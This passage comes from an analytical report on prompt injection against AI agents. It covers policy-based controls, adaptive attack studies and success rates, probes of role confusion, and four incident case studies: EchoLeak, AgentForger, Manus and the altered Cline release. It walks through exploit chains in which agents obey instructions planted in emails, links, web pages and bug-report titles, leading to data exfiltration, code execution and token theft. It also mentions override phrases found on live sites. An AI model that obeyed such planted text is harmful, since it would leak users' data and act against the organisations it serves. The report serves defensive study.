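Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) make a stronger promise in *Authenticated Workflows*. Their system checks a cryptographic signature and a policy whenever an agent's work crosses one of four boundaries (prompts, tools, data and stored context), and it blocks any operation that lacks a valid signature or breaks a policy. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security.

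A policy has three parts: the resources it allows (R), the resources it denies (D), and further constraints (C), such as a payment limit. When two policies apply to the same action, the system combines them:

R = R₁ ∩ R₂

D = D₁ ∪ D₂

C = the stricter of C₁ and C₂

The agent may use a resource only if both policies allow it and neither denies it. If the company caps payments at €10,000 and the finance department caps them at €5,000, the limit is €5,000. Adding a policy can therefore never widen an agent's permissions, and nobody lower in the organisation can lift a ban set above them. Policies can also require a signed statement that an earlier step took place. For the payment agent, that step could be an employee confirming the supplier's bank details.

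These results assume that attackers cannot forge signatures without the keys, that the services storing policies and identities are trustworthy, that the code making the checks runs correctly, and that the agent cannot bypass that code. These assumptions are normal in computer security, though the last may be hard to satisfy for an agent that can run arbitrary commands on an employee's laptop.

The larger gap is that Rajagopalan and Rao leave customers to write the policies, and a missing policy adds no constraint. If the finance department has set a payment limit but no rule about recipients, a €4,000 payment to an attacker's account can carry a valid signature and satisfy every policy. The claim that an attacker would have to break cryptography is therefore true only of actions that some policy forbids. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system caught every violation in 174 test cases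 and raised no false alarms. This is good evidence that the code enforces the policies it is given, but not that companies will write the right ones.

### Objections to limiting authority

Policies are hard to write, as the rule against tainted payments showed. Bhattarai and Vu take this objection more seriously than any other and reply that blocking some legitimate actions is acceptable. Software from Nikolaou and colleagues can help by checking a plan before any tool runs. It uses rules about the order of steps, such as a ban on disconnecting a computer from the network before somebody has confirmed the alert. If the plan breaks a rule, the software shows the planner how, and the planner tries again. The software sometimes rejects safe plans because it can only approximate how often a loop will run.

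ToolFence has a model write the permissions from each request, which saves the operator work but makes the permissions depend on what the request says. In an experiment that scored 285 unauthorised calls, the full system let through five, all from one task in which the user's own request named the attacker's account as a new landlord's. An attacker who has already deceived the user can get past a policy based on the user's request.

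Open-ended tasks are a harder problem because the text an agent reads has to influence what it does next. If the clerk asks the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's registration guide, nobody can list those steps before reading the guide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues deliberately design their patterns to stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as those agents depend on current language models. ToolFence instead sends any unlisted call to a second, isolated model, which can approve only that call. In one experiment, removing this step reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. But the step again relies on a model to grant authority, and attackers who spread their instructions over several records sometimes obtained permissions that were too broad.

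An operator can instead ask a person to approve actions, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe ones. The risk also depends on what the person approves. Dongol describes a user, Alice, who approves a reply to an email. If her approval covers the next use of the sending tool, an injected call can use it up by sending her private data first, and her own reply never goes out. If she approves the exact message, the injected call can send only that message. The payment agent should therefore ask the clerk to approve a particular account and amount, not the use of the payment tool. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the agent has to ask only about payments that depend on untrusted data.

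A permitted action can also use false data. Brandt might send a genuine invoice for too much, or an employee might enter the wrong account in the supplier database. Labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Bhattarai and Vu limit their claims to unauthorised actions for this reason.

Excess authority is clearly a root cause of the footer attack if the clerk asked only for a list of invoices. But even an agent that had to pay an invoice needed permission to pay only the accounts in the supplier database, and that limit would have stopped the transfer. Application security specialists would call the limit an allow-list and its absence a failure of input validation, so the fix is the same few lines of code under either diagnosis.

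## Whether filters and role training hold against attackers who adapt

A company would need an allow-list less if its agent's model almost never obeyed instructions in a stranger's email. AI laboratories report progress towards such models. In July 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The laboratories support such claims with attack success rates, which have fallen over recent generations of Claude.

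People who prefer controls outside the model reply that these rates mostly reflect attackers who didn't try hard enough. Willison, who is somewhere in between, accepts that training appears to make injection much harder, but he still advises against any production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. In his view, 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Even if future attackers are no more skilled, 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.06% per attempt. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

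OpenAI also trains its models to resist injection, but it admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Both sides agree that attack success rates are falling, but they disagree about how much protection a low rate offers once an attacker adapts to the defence.

### Static and adaptive tests

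A static test runs a fixed set of attacks against every defence. It takes little effort to run and lets researchers compare defences on equal terms. But the attacks are usually older than the defence, and its designers may have trained it on similar ones.

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or can discover how the defence works and revises the attack after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that only this kind of test provides much evidence about security. Computer security researchers have long assumed that attackers know a system's design and have plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues also reject as inadequate the common practice of running a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence being tested.

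An attacker with full access can read the model's weights and internal calculations. One with less access sees only the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs, or only the output itself. Somebody who emails false invoices to the payment agent sees even less, perhaps just whether the money arrives. But an attacker who knows which model the company uses can first test the attack on their own copy of the agent.

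### What a 1% success rate means

If each email attack on the payment agent has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). After 459 emails, the chance is 99%.

Independence means that each attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened in the others. This assumption can fail. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one who keeps sending the same email may succeed less often, because a model that ignored the email once will probably ignore it again.

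The formula is also wrong if it uses an average success rate when rates vary widely between tasks. If an attack always succeeds on one of 100 tasks and never on the other 99, its average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen task still have only a 1% chance of success.

Published results show that repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts, and 63% within 100. Independent attempts would have given 38% within ten and 99% within 100, so the formula was close for ten attempts but much too high for 100. The technology news site VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface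 without extra safeguards. Attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, whereas the formula gives almost 100% for 200. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

Some tasks probably resisted nearly every attack in these tests. But a buyer who knew only Opus 4.5's single-attempt rate would still have underestimated a persistent attacker's chance of success by a factor of 13.

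### The 2025 adaptive study

Nasr and Carlini's team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so this criticism of existing defences came partly from companies that train models to resist injection. The team tested twelve defences of four kinds:

- **Prompting.** These defences change the text around untrusted data, as spotlighting does, or repeat the user's request after it.
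- **Training.** The designers fine-tune a model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters.** A separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe before or after the main model processes it.
- **Secret checks.** The software runs a hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, such as whether the model can still repeat a code word after reading the data.

Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers for themselves. The other ten address prompt injection.

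Most of the agent tests used an automated search as the attacker. One language model proposed wordings, another scored how close each came to succeeding, and software used the best ones to start the next round. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. It had access to the agent's outputs and, when attacking a filter, the filter's confidence score. The team also used reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model on its own successes, and held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants. The competitors could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them whether a defence was running.

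The table compares AgentDojo's standard static attack with the automated search for two of the four models tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: static | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
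| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest evidence against relying on static tests. No static attack succeeded against the model, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded against the undefended model in three-quarters of scenarios. The search usually needed few queries, with the median number before the first success ranging from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence.

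Training on known attacks did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3 70B trained to resist injection, 5% of static attacks and 96% of adaptive ones succeeded. Knowing the defence helped the attacker but wasn't essential. Against MELON on the ordinary Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how MELON worked and in 95% with it.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A company would probably have to make it less strict before using it, and then it might stop fewer attacks.

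Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences added no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini by 28 points. That reduction may not be real, since results varied widely between runs of the search and the team ran it only once per scenario. The human competition tried spotlighting on a single scenario, and attackers did better against the defended version for four of six models.

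People were better attackers than the search software. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the software succeeded in 69% of them. Most submissions failed, though. When GPT-5 Mini ran with spotlighting, fewer than 1% of human submissions succeeded, but at least one person still got through. The same defence can therefore look strong or weak, depending on whether a report gives the share of submissions that succeeded or whether any did.

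The study has limits that matter for the payment agent. It left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, and its models are now from an older generation. It also left out designs such as CaMeL that set their plan before reading outside data, because planted text couldn't have changed the plan in most of the chosen scenarios. So it shows that many defences inside the model's context fail, but it doesn't compare them with outside controls under the same attack.

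Zhan, Fang and colleagues, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, also got past all eight of the agent defences they tested, with success rates above 50%. Adapting an attack is getting easier. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the source code of three defences, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote new attacks, which raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

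### Rates for newer models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public contest. In it, 464 people attacked 13 models about 272,000 times and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

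Only one in 200 attack attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that attackers were not running out of ideas.

The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than real life, because they saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't test attacks that develop over several turns.

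For comparison with the live contest, they also replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, including none of those that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models. But the 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. A static test built mainly from attacks on weaker models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

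Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, gives newer figures from a Gray Swan benchmark. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these rates of success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
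| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, those rates would rise to about 3% and 7% within 15 attempts, slightly more than the benchmark found. These results aren't comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5, which came from a different test with up to 100 attempts. They were also reported by a company comparing its own models with its rivals', although an outside firm supplied the benchmark. Even so, a tenfold gap between leading models is hard to explain unless training makes a real difference.

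Filters and other safeguards can stop many attacks that training alone does not. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios.

These attackers were less adaptive than those in the 2025 study. For an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic describes an attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, it succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. An attacker that combines known techniques is harder to resist than a fixed list of attacks, but the search in the 2025 study went further by using each filter's confidence score to improve its wording. A browser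 agent that blocks every attack in a test like Anthropic's could still fail against that kind of search.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks that arrive through connectors (links to outside services such as email).

### How a model registers roles

The rates don't show why a model resists. The model might recognise that a command came from a tool result and give it no authority, or it might recognise the command as an attack because it resembles attacks in the model's training data. Recognising the source should also work against attacks with new wording, but recognising the resemblance may not.

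In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tried to tell the two apart using probes, which are small classifiers that read information from the numbers a model computes for each token. They took passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, changing only the role tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. They then trained probes to predict from the internal numbers which tag surrounded a token. Since the words didn't differ between copies, a probe could learn only the difference that the tags made.

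The researchers then applied the probes to 200 real conversations. For each token of the users' text, a probe estimated "Userness", the probability that the token belonged to the user role. They measured Userness once with the text in the correct user tags and again with the same text in tool tags, which is how a command in an email would reach the payment agent.

The style of the text affected how the models registered it far more than the tags did. Under the tool tags, Userness averaged 76% to 88% across four models, though it should have been almost zero if the tags had decided the role. The estimated probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. The tags did have some effect, lowering Userness from 99.7% to 87.6% in one model.

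Another experiment linked Userness to attack success. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. The command stayed the same while 212 templates varied the text around it, and some attributed it to the user. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by the Userness of the command itself. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. In a separate test, text that imitated a model's own reasoning was much more persuasive than the same argument in a different style.

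The link between Userness and success may not be wholly causal. A claim that the user wrote something could persuade the model in some other way and also raise Userness. The researchers partly address this by showing that higher Userness went with higher success even among templates that all made this claim.

They conclude that current models resist injection by memorising attacks, not by perceiving roles. The probe results cover only four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B). Outsiders can't probe the Claude and GPT models that have low rates in their system cards, because the makers don't release the weights.

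### Is resistance only memorisation?

OpenAI's IH-Challenge experiment is the best available test of this conclusion because it evaluated a trained model on attacks and tasks that weren't in its training set. Guo and colleagues found that the model improved against three kinds of held-out attack, including text that impersonated a system message. Such text should fool a model that judges roles by style.

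The improvement also carried over to different tasks. In conversations from earlier attacks on OpenAI models, the trained model resolved 95% of conflicts between system and user instructions correctly, up from 84%. For conflicts between developer and user instructions, its score rose from 83% to 95%. For conflicts between system and developer instructions, it stayed at 86%.

The improvement is too broad for the model to have only memorised particular attacks, but it doesn't show that the model recognises roles. The model could have learned to resist any attempt to override earlier instructions, whatever its source, in which case the role tags would still have little influence. This is a guess, because nobody has published role-probe results for the IH-Challenge model.

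In the same experiment, determined human attackers succeeded in 1.5% of attempts before the training and 0.4% after it. OpenAI also trained an automated attacker against the finished model, and this attacker progressed more slowly when a second copy of the model checked each response. On static tests, safeguards like this second copy had added little to the trained model's robustness and sometimes reduced it. A developer who relied only on static tests might therefore have discarded a safeguard that helps against adaptive attackers.

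Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, re-examined five methods of detecting injections from a model's internal state (*Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, October 2026). They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and separated the successful attacks from the failed ones. They then measured how well each method distinguished each group from 1,000 harmless inputs.

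Each score below is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless input. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker: attention drawn away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
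| Exposure probe: whether the agent has just read an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe: how far the text registers as a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens: attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield: whether the prompt contains an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

J-Lens and PIShield were better at detecting attacks that failed. A likely reason is that the model can easily recognise and refuse an obvious attack. The other three signals were better at detecting attacks that succeeded, which suggests they measure how much the planted text influences the model. A filter that is very good at detecting injections may therefore be worst at detecting those that succeed.

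The role probe gives Ye's theory some support, because on two new models successful attacks registered as privileged text more strongly than failed ones. But the difference on Gemma was small (0.802 against 0.757), so role confusion can't be the main reason some attacks succeeded there and others failed. Gupta and Tembey also changed the measure from Userness to its equivalent for system messages, so this isn't a direct replication.

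They also cite a study of Qwen3-8B that is hard to reconcile with the theory that agents fall for injections only because they fail to notice them. A probe flagged 634 turns in which the agent had read an injection. In 47% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but still took an action that did nothing to avoid it.

Gupta and Tembey call their results an early indication because they tested two fairly small models with one prompt format. They also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions. None of the attackers could see the detectors' scores, so the results don't show whether any of the five signals would still work against the kind of search that defeated the filters in 2025.

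Together, these studies support a narrower conclusion than Ye's. In the open models tested, role tags are a weak signal that an attacker's style can override. Training can still teach a model to resist attacks it has never seen, though researchers don't yet know how.

### Results that would move each side

Sceptics of training should change their minds if, in a long public contest, new successful attacks became rare while attempts continued to rise. The attackers would need full details of the defence, a large budget and an agent with real tools, so that low success rates would reflect the model and not a lack of effort. This result wouldn't refute Bhattarai and Vu's claim that training can't guarantee separation, but it would make the missing guarantee less important in practice. Sceptics should also change their minds if trained models began to register user-style text in a tool result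 internally as tool text, and new attacks failed as a result. Ye's explanation would then no longer apply to those models.

Supporters of training should change their minds if the kind of attacker used in 2025 could still beat the newest models most of the time, even with filters running. The rates in the system cards would then look like GPT-5 Mini's zeros in the static test.

Outside controls also need testing against attackers who adapt, as Narisetty and colleagues (2026) did in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Their results were consistent with deterministic controls being harder to defeat than detection inside the model's context, but the researchers say the results don't establish this. A more convincing experiment would give the same attackers the same payment tasks under both kinds of defence and count false account numbers as well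 as added steps. If the attackers got as many false payments past the outside controls as past in-context detection, the case for outside controls would be much weaker.

Better evidence may come from contests already under way. Gray Swan repeated its arena several times up to August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty, sponsored by several laboratories, for injections against production agents. The results would be useful here only if they included how many attempts failed and whether successes became rarer as the contest went on.

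## Which failures decided the recorded attacks

Contests measure how often attacks succeed under rules the organisers set. Four attacks on products that companies already use have detailed public accounts, and they show how several safeguards can fail together. In three, researchers demonstrated the attack and reported the flaw to the vendor. In the fourth, someone published an altered version of a coding tool without permission, and users installed it. For each failure, the question is whether fixing it alone would have stopped the attack.

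### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the security company Aim Labs got Copilot to leak such data without a click from the employee:

1. An outsider emails the employee. Microsoft's injection classifier lets the email through because its instructions seem to be meant for a human reader.
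2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search brings the email into the context along with internal documents. The email covers many office topics, which makes this more likely.
3. The model follows the email and puts the most sensitive information it can find into a web address.
4. Microsoft's software is supposed to remove outside links from the reply, but it misses an alternative way of writing them.
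5. The address is for an image, so the browser requests it automatically. The browser accepts images only from approved sites, but one of these is a Microsoft Teams service that passes the request on to the attacker.

The link filter's failure to recognise every form of link is the clearest root cause. Every version of the attack that Ravia describes needed an outside address to remain in Copilot's reply, so a filter that caught all links would have stopped them all. Taking the Teams service off the approved list would have stopped only the fully automatic version. A SharePoint route would still have worked if the employee accepted an invitation, and so would an ordinary link if the employee clicked it.

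The classifier's failure is a contributing cause. A better-trained classifier might have caught this email, but Ravia points out that injections vary enormously in topic, tone and language, and that good training data is scarce.

EchoLeak would also have failed if the model had never obeyed emails, or if the system had kept outside emails away from internal documents. Ravia considers the lack of that separation the main fault and calls it an "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's text makes the model use data the outsider has no right to see. Willison disagrees that this is new. In a blog post, he calls EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, all of which combined private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Ravia's diagnosis implies a barrier between the email and the data, while Willison's implies that closing the way out would also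 work, as a complete link filter would have done.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but he doesn't say what the patch changed, so his account doesn't show whether it removed a root cause. He mentions that Aim Labs found several versions of the attack. A patch that only removed the Teams service would have left some of them working.

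### AgentForger in OpenAI's Workspace Agents

OpenAI's Workspace Agents product lets employees build an agent by describing it in ordinary language. The agent can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that a single link could drive the whole building process.

The attack required an employee who was logged in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already connected at least one service. If the employee clicked the attacker's link to ChatGPT's own website, the page took text from the link and submitted it to the agent builder. In Zenity's test, the builder then created an agent, gave it access to the employee's connected services, turned off the approval requirement for Outlook and published the agent. It also scheduled the agent to run every five minutes and started it in Preview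 Mode, which acts on real accounts. The agent then followed instructions in the attacker's emails.

In further tests, Zenity Labs had the agent map the organisation's staff and projects, find pay data, and email the attacker a password from Slack. The agent also sent colleagues a link to a fake login page. Zenity carried out all of this itself and doesn't describe any victims.

Zenity names two root causes. The page acted on text from a link without asking the employee to confirm it, and the builder allowed the same text to change security settings. The page had presented the attacker's text as the employee's own request, so the model's handling of roles was not the problem.

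According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June 2026, four days after Zenity reported it, by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. That fix alone would have stopped the attack, because the link would have opened the builder with nothing to carry out.

Protecting the approval settings alone would have done less. By default, the agent asks before it takes an action such as sending an email, so the employee could have stopped the data from leaving. But the unwanted agent would still have existed, and a busy employee might have approved the request. The unprotected settings are therefore a contributing cause by the stricter test. They still matter, because an attacker who found another way to get text into the builder could exploit them. An approval rule that only an administrator could change would prevent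 that.

The Decoder reports Zenity's claim that the flaw affected every organisation that used Workspace Agents with connected services. That group excludes many ChatGPT customers, because the product was off by default for Enterprise customers at launch and an administrator had to enable it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*.

### The Manus email flaw

Manus is a general-purpose agent that can read its user's Gmail and run code. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, from October 2026, describes tests by Salt Labs. The researchers first sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus warned its user about it. But they noticed that Manus had started to carry out the instruction before a security check interrupted it.

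The researchers then hid harmless JavaScript in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the code on the server while trying to decode it, and warned the user only afterward.

A decoder that could only return text would have stopped this attack however the attacker disguised the code, and so would a model that treated the email purely as information. The security check's failure to recognise the encoding is only a contributing cause, because an attacker can try other encodings, as Salt Labs did before it found one that worked.

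Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. TechRadar doesn't describe the repair. If Manus's developers only changed the check to recognise this encoding, they blocked this email but left the underlying fault. Embrace The Red's earlier *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an injection that made Manus open part of its machine to the public internet without asking anyone. A safe decoder wouldn't have prevented that, because the attack used a different tool. In both cases, outside text could trigger a risky action before a person had approved it.

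The Salt Labs test proved that an email could run code on the server. That code was one basic statement, so the test did not prove that an attacker could have stolen anything from the server, and the headline overstates the result.

### The altered release of Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed the tool also got OpenClaw, a legitimate agent they hadn't asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

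The company's own account is by Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who had reported the weakness, tells his side in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attack from public GitHub records. Together they describe this sequence:

1. In December 2025, Cline set up an automated job in which Claude sorted the bug reports that people filed on GitHub. Anyone with an account could file one. The software copied each report's title into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run shell commands.
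2. On 28 January 2026, someone filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The package ran the intruder's code.
3. The sorting job couldn't publish software, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. By replacing files there, the intruder could run code in the nightly job, which held the publishing tokens.
4. Those tokens also worked for ordinary releases.
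5. On 9 February, Khan published his findings after more than five weeks without a reply from Cline. The company removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and set about replacing its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token.
6. Eight days later, someone used the surviving token to publish the altered version.

The link between the bug report and the stolen token is a strong inference but isn't proven. Bargury recovered the report's title from a public archive, but not the scripts the intruder's package ran. Khan had found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. He thought the sorting job was the most obvious way in but couldn't be sure.

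This was a real intrusion, but probably not a criminal campaign. Khan had tested the attack in a public copy of Cline's code, and Bargury concludes that a bug hunter found those tests and copied them. The altered release contained no malware, and Cline's program was otherwise identical to the previous version.

Any one of five repairs would have prevented the release if Cline had made it in time:

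- **No shell access.** An agent that sorts bug reports needs to read files and post replies, not run arbitrary commands.
- **A model that ignored the title.** Khan's test instructions worked every time against Claude Opus 4.5, the model that resisted 99.5% of attempts in Gray Swan's contest. One likely reason is a lost role label, because Cline's software had placed the title inside its own instructions.
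- **Separate storage for the release job.** The intruder's code could then not have reached the tokens by this route.
- **Separate tokens for nightly releases.** The intruder could have tampered with a nightly version but not published an ordinary one.
- **Proper revocation.** Deleting the right token on 9 February would have made the stolen copy useless.

Removing the sorting job on 9 February was too late to stop the attack by itself, because the intruder probably already had the token. Removing it before 28 January would have prevented the intrusion. Cline also missed a warning on 10 February, when Khan passed on an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working credentials. The company replied the next day that it had replaced them all, but its staff had relied on an npm page that listed no active tokens and didn't show the exposed one.

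Cline now publishes without long-lived npm tokens and attaches a build attestation to each release. It also checks that an old credential no longer works.

### The four cases by failure

The table applies the six diagnoses to the four cases and adds a row for recovery, which none of them covers.

| Failure | EchoLeak | AgentForger | Manus | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unvalidated data | Root: filter missed a form of link | Root: page submitted a link's text without confirmation | Root: decoder ran text as code | None: the title was valid text |
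| Roles not enforced | Root: model obeyed an email | Label lost: the text arrived as the user's request | Root: agent acted on an email | Root: label lost, and model obeyed a title |
| Unproven components | None | None | None | Root: release job ran replaced files |
| Unmonitored metadata | None | None | None | Carried the text in a title |
| Stored context | Kept the email until a search found it | Kept the forged agent running | None | None |
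| Too much authority | Root: outside email could draw on internal data | Contributing: text could turn off approvals | Root: reading email could lead to running code | Root: sorting agent had a shell |
| Failed recovery | None | None | None | Root: stolen token stayed active |

Excess authority appears in every column, partly because the category is so broad. An agent can do harm only through its permissions, so an investigator can nearly always find one to blame. The diagnosis is more convincing when the task didn't need the permission, as with shell access in Cline's sorting job.

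The role entries assume a perfect model, as the footer example did. But in all four cases, ordinary code or a different setting could have stopped the attack however the attacker worded the text. Somebody chose to publish these four cases in detail, so they can't show how often each failure occurs in attacks overall.

### Hostile text on live websites

Attackers plant instructions for agents on public web pages. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint described ten examples, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Some were almost harmless. One was an instruction not to answer questions about the page, supposedly for copyright reasons, and another was meant to make the AI credit a particular consultant and recommend his services. Others were meant to delete files, obtain a secret key or send $5,000 through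 PayPal.

Mayur Sewani of Forcepoint argues that the PayPal text was a working attack rather than a probe, because it specified the amount, the address and each step. Those details are good evidence of what its author wanted, but they don't show that any agent read the page, obeyed the text or had permission to pay. Infosecurity Magazine mentions no evidence of success, such as a payment record, an agent's log or a report from a victim. It also doesn't give the number of pages Forcepoint searched, so the ten examples don't establish a rate.

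This kind of search may also miss more capable attackers. Forcepoint found that many of the texts used stock phrases, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. The EchoLeak email never mentioned an AI, and a search for those phrases wouldn't have found it.

### What the systematic review counts

The review by Truong-Le and colleagues covers many more attacks, but it is a count of the published literature. They screened 186 sources dated up to July 2026 and kept 98, including research papers, vendors' advisories and incident reports. From these they extracted 284 attacks and 452 safeguards.

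These totals depend on the coding rules. Two attacks count as separate if they work by different mechanisms or differ in an essential condition, such as the access the attacker needs. A new wording, target model or goal doesn't make a new attack. Each attack goes into one class according to its "decisive causal mechanism".

| Class | Attacks | Sources with such attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and actions | 70 | 21 |
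| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 | 38 |
| Skills and supply chain | 51 | 17 |
| Memory and retrieval | 34 | 21 |
| Computer use and coding agents | 24 | 10 |
| Backdoors | 19 | 14 |
| Several agents working together | 18 | 12 |
| Goals, tasks and plans | 11 | 4 |

Tool attacks are the largest class by number of attacks, but prompt injection appears in the most sources, so the ranking depends on whether we count attacks or sources.

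The review also groups attacks by where hostile content enters and what triggers it. The most common combination is a tool description that takes effect when the agent chooses or calls a tool (33 attacks). The next most common are outside content that takes effect as soon as the agent processes it (28), skill files that take effect when code runs (22) and tool results that take effect immediately (18). Another 16 attacks spread through messages between agents, 13 stay inactive in a model's weights, adapter or template until triggered, and 10 enter through memory and take effect when the agent recalls them. Some of these patterns follow from the definitions. For example, all 19 backdoor attacks depend on a trigger because a backdoor is defined as having one.

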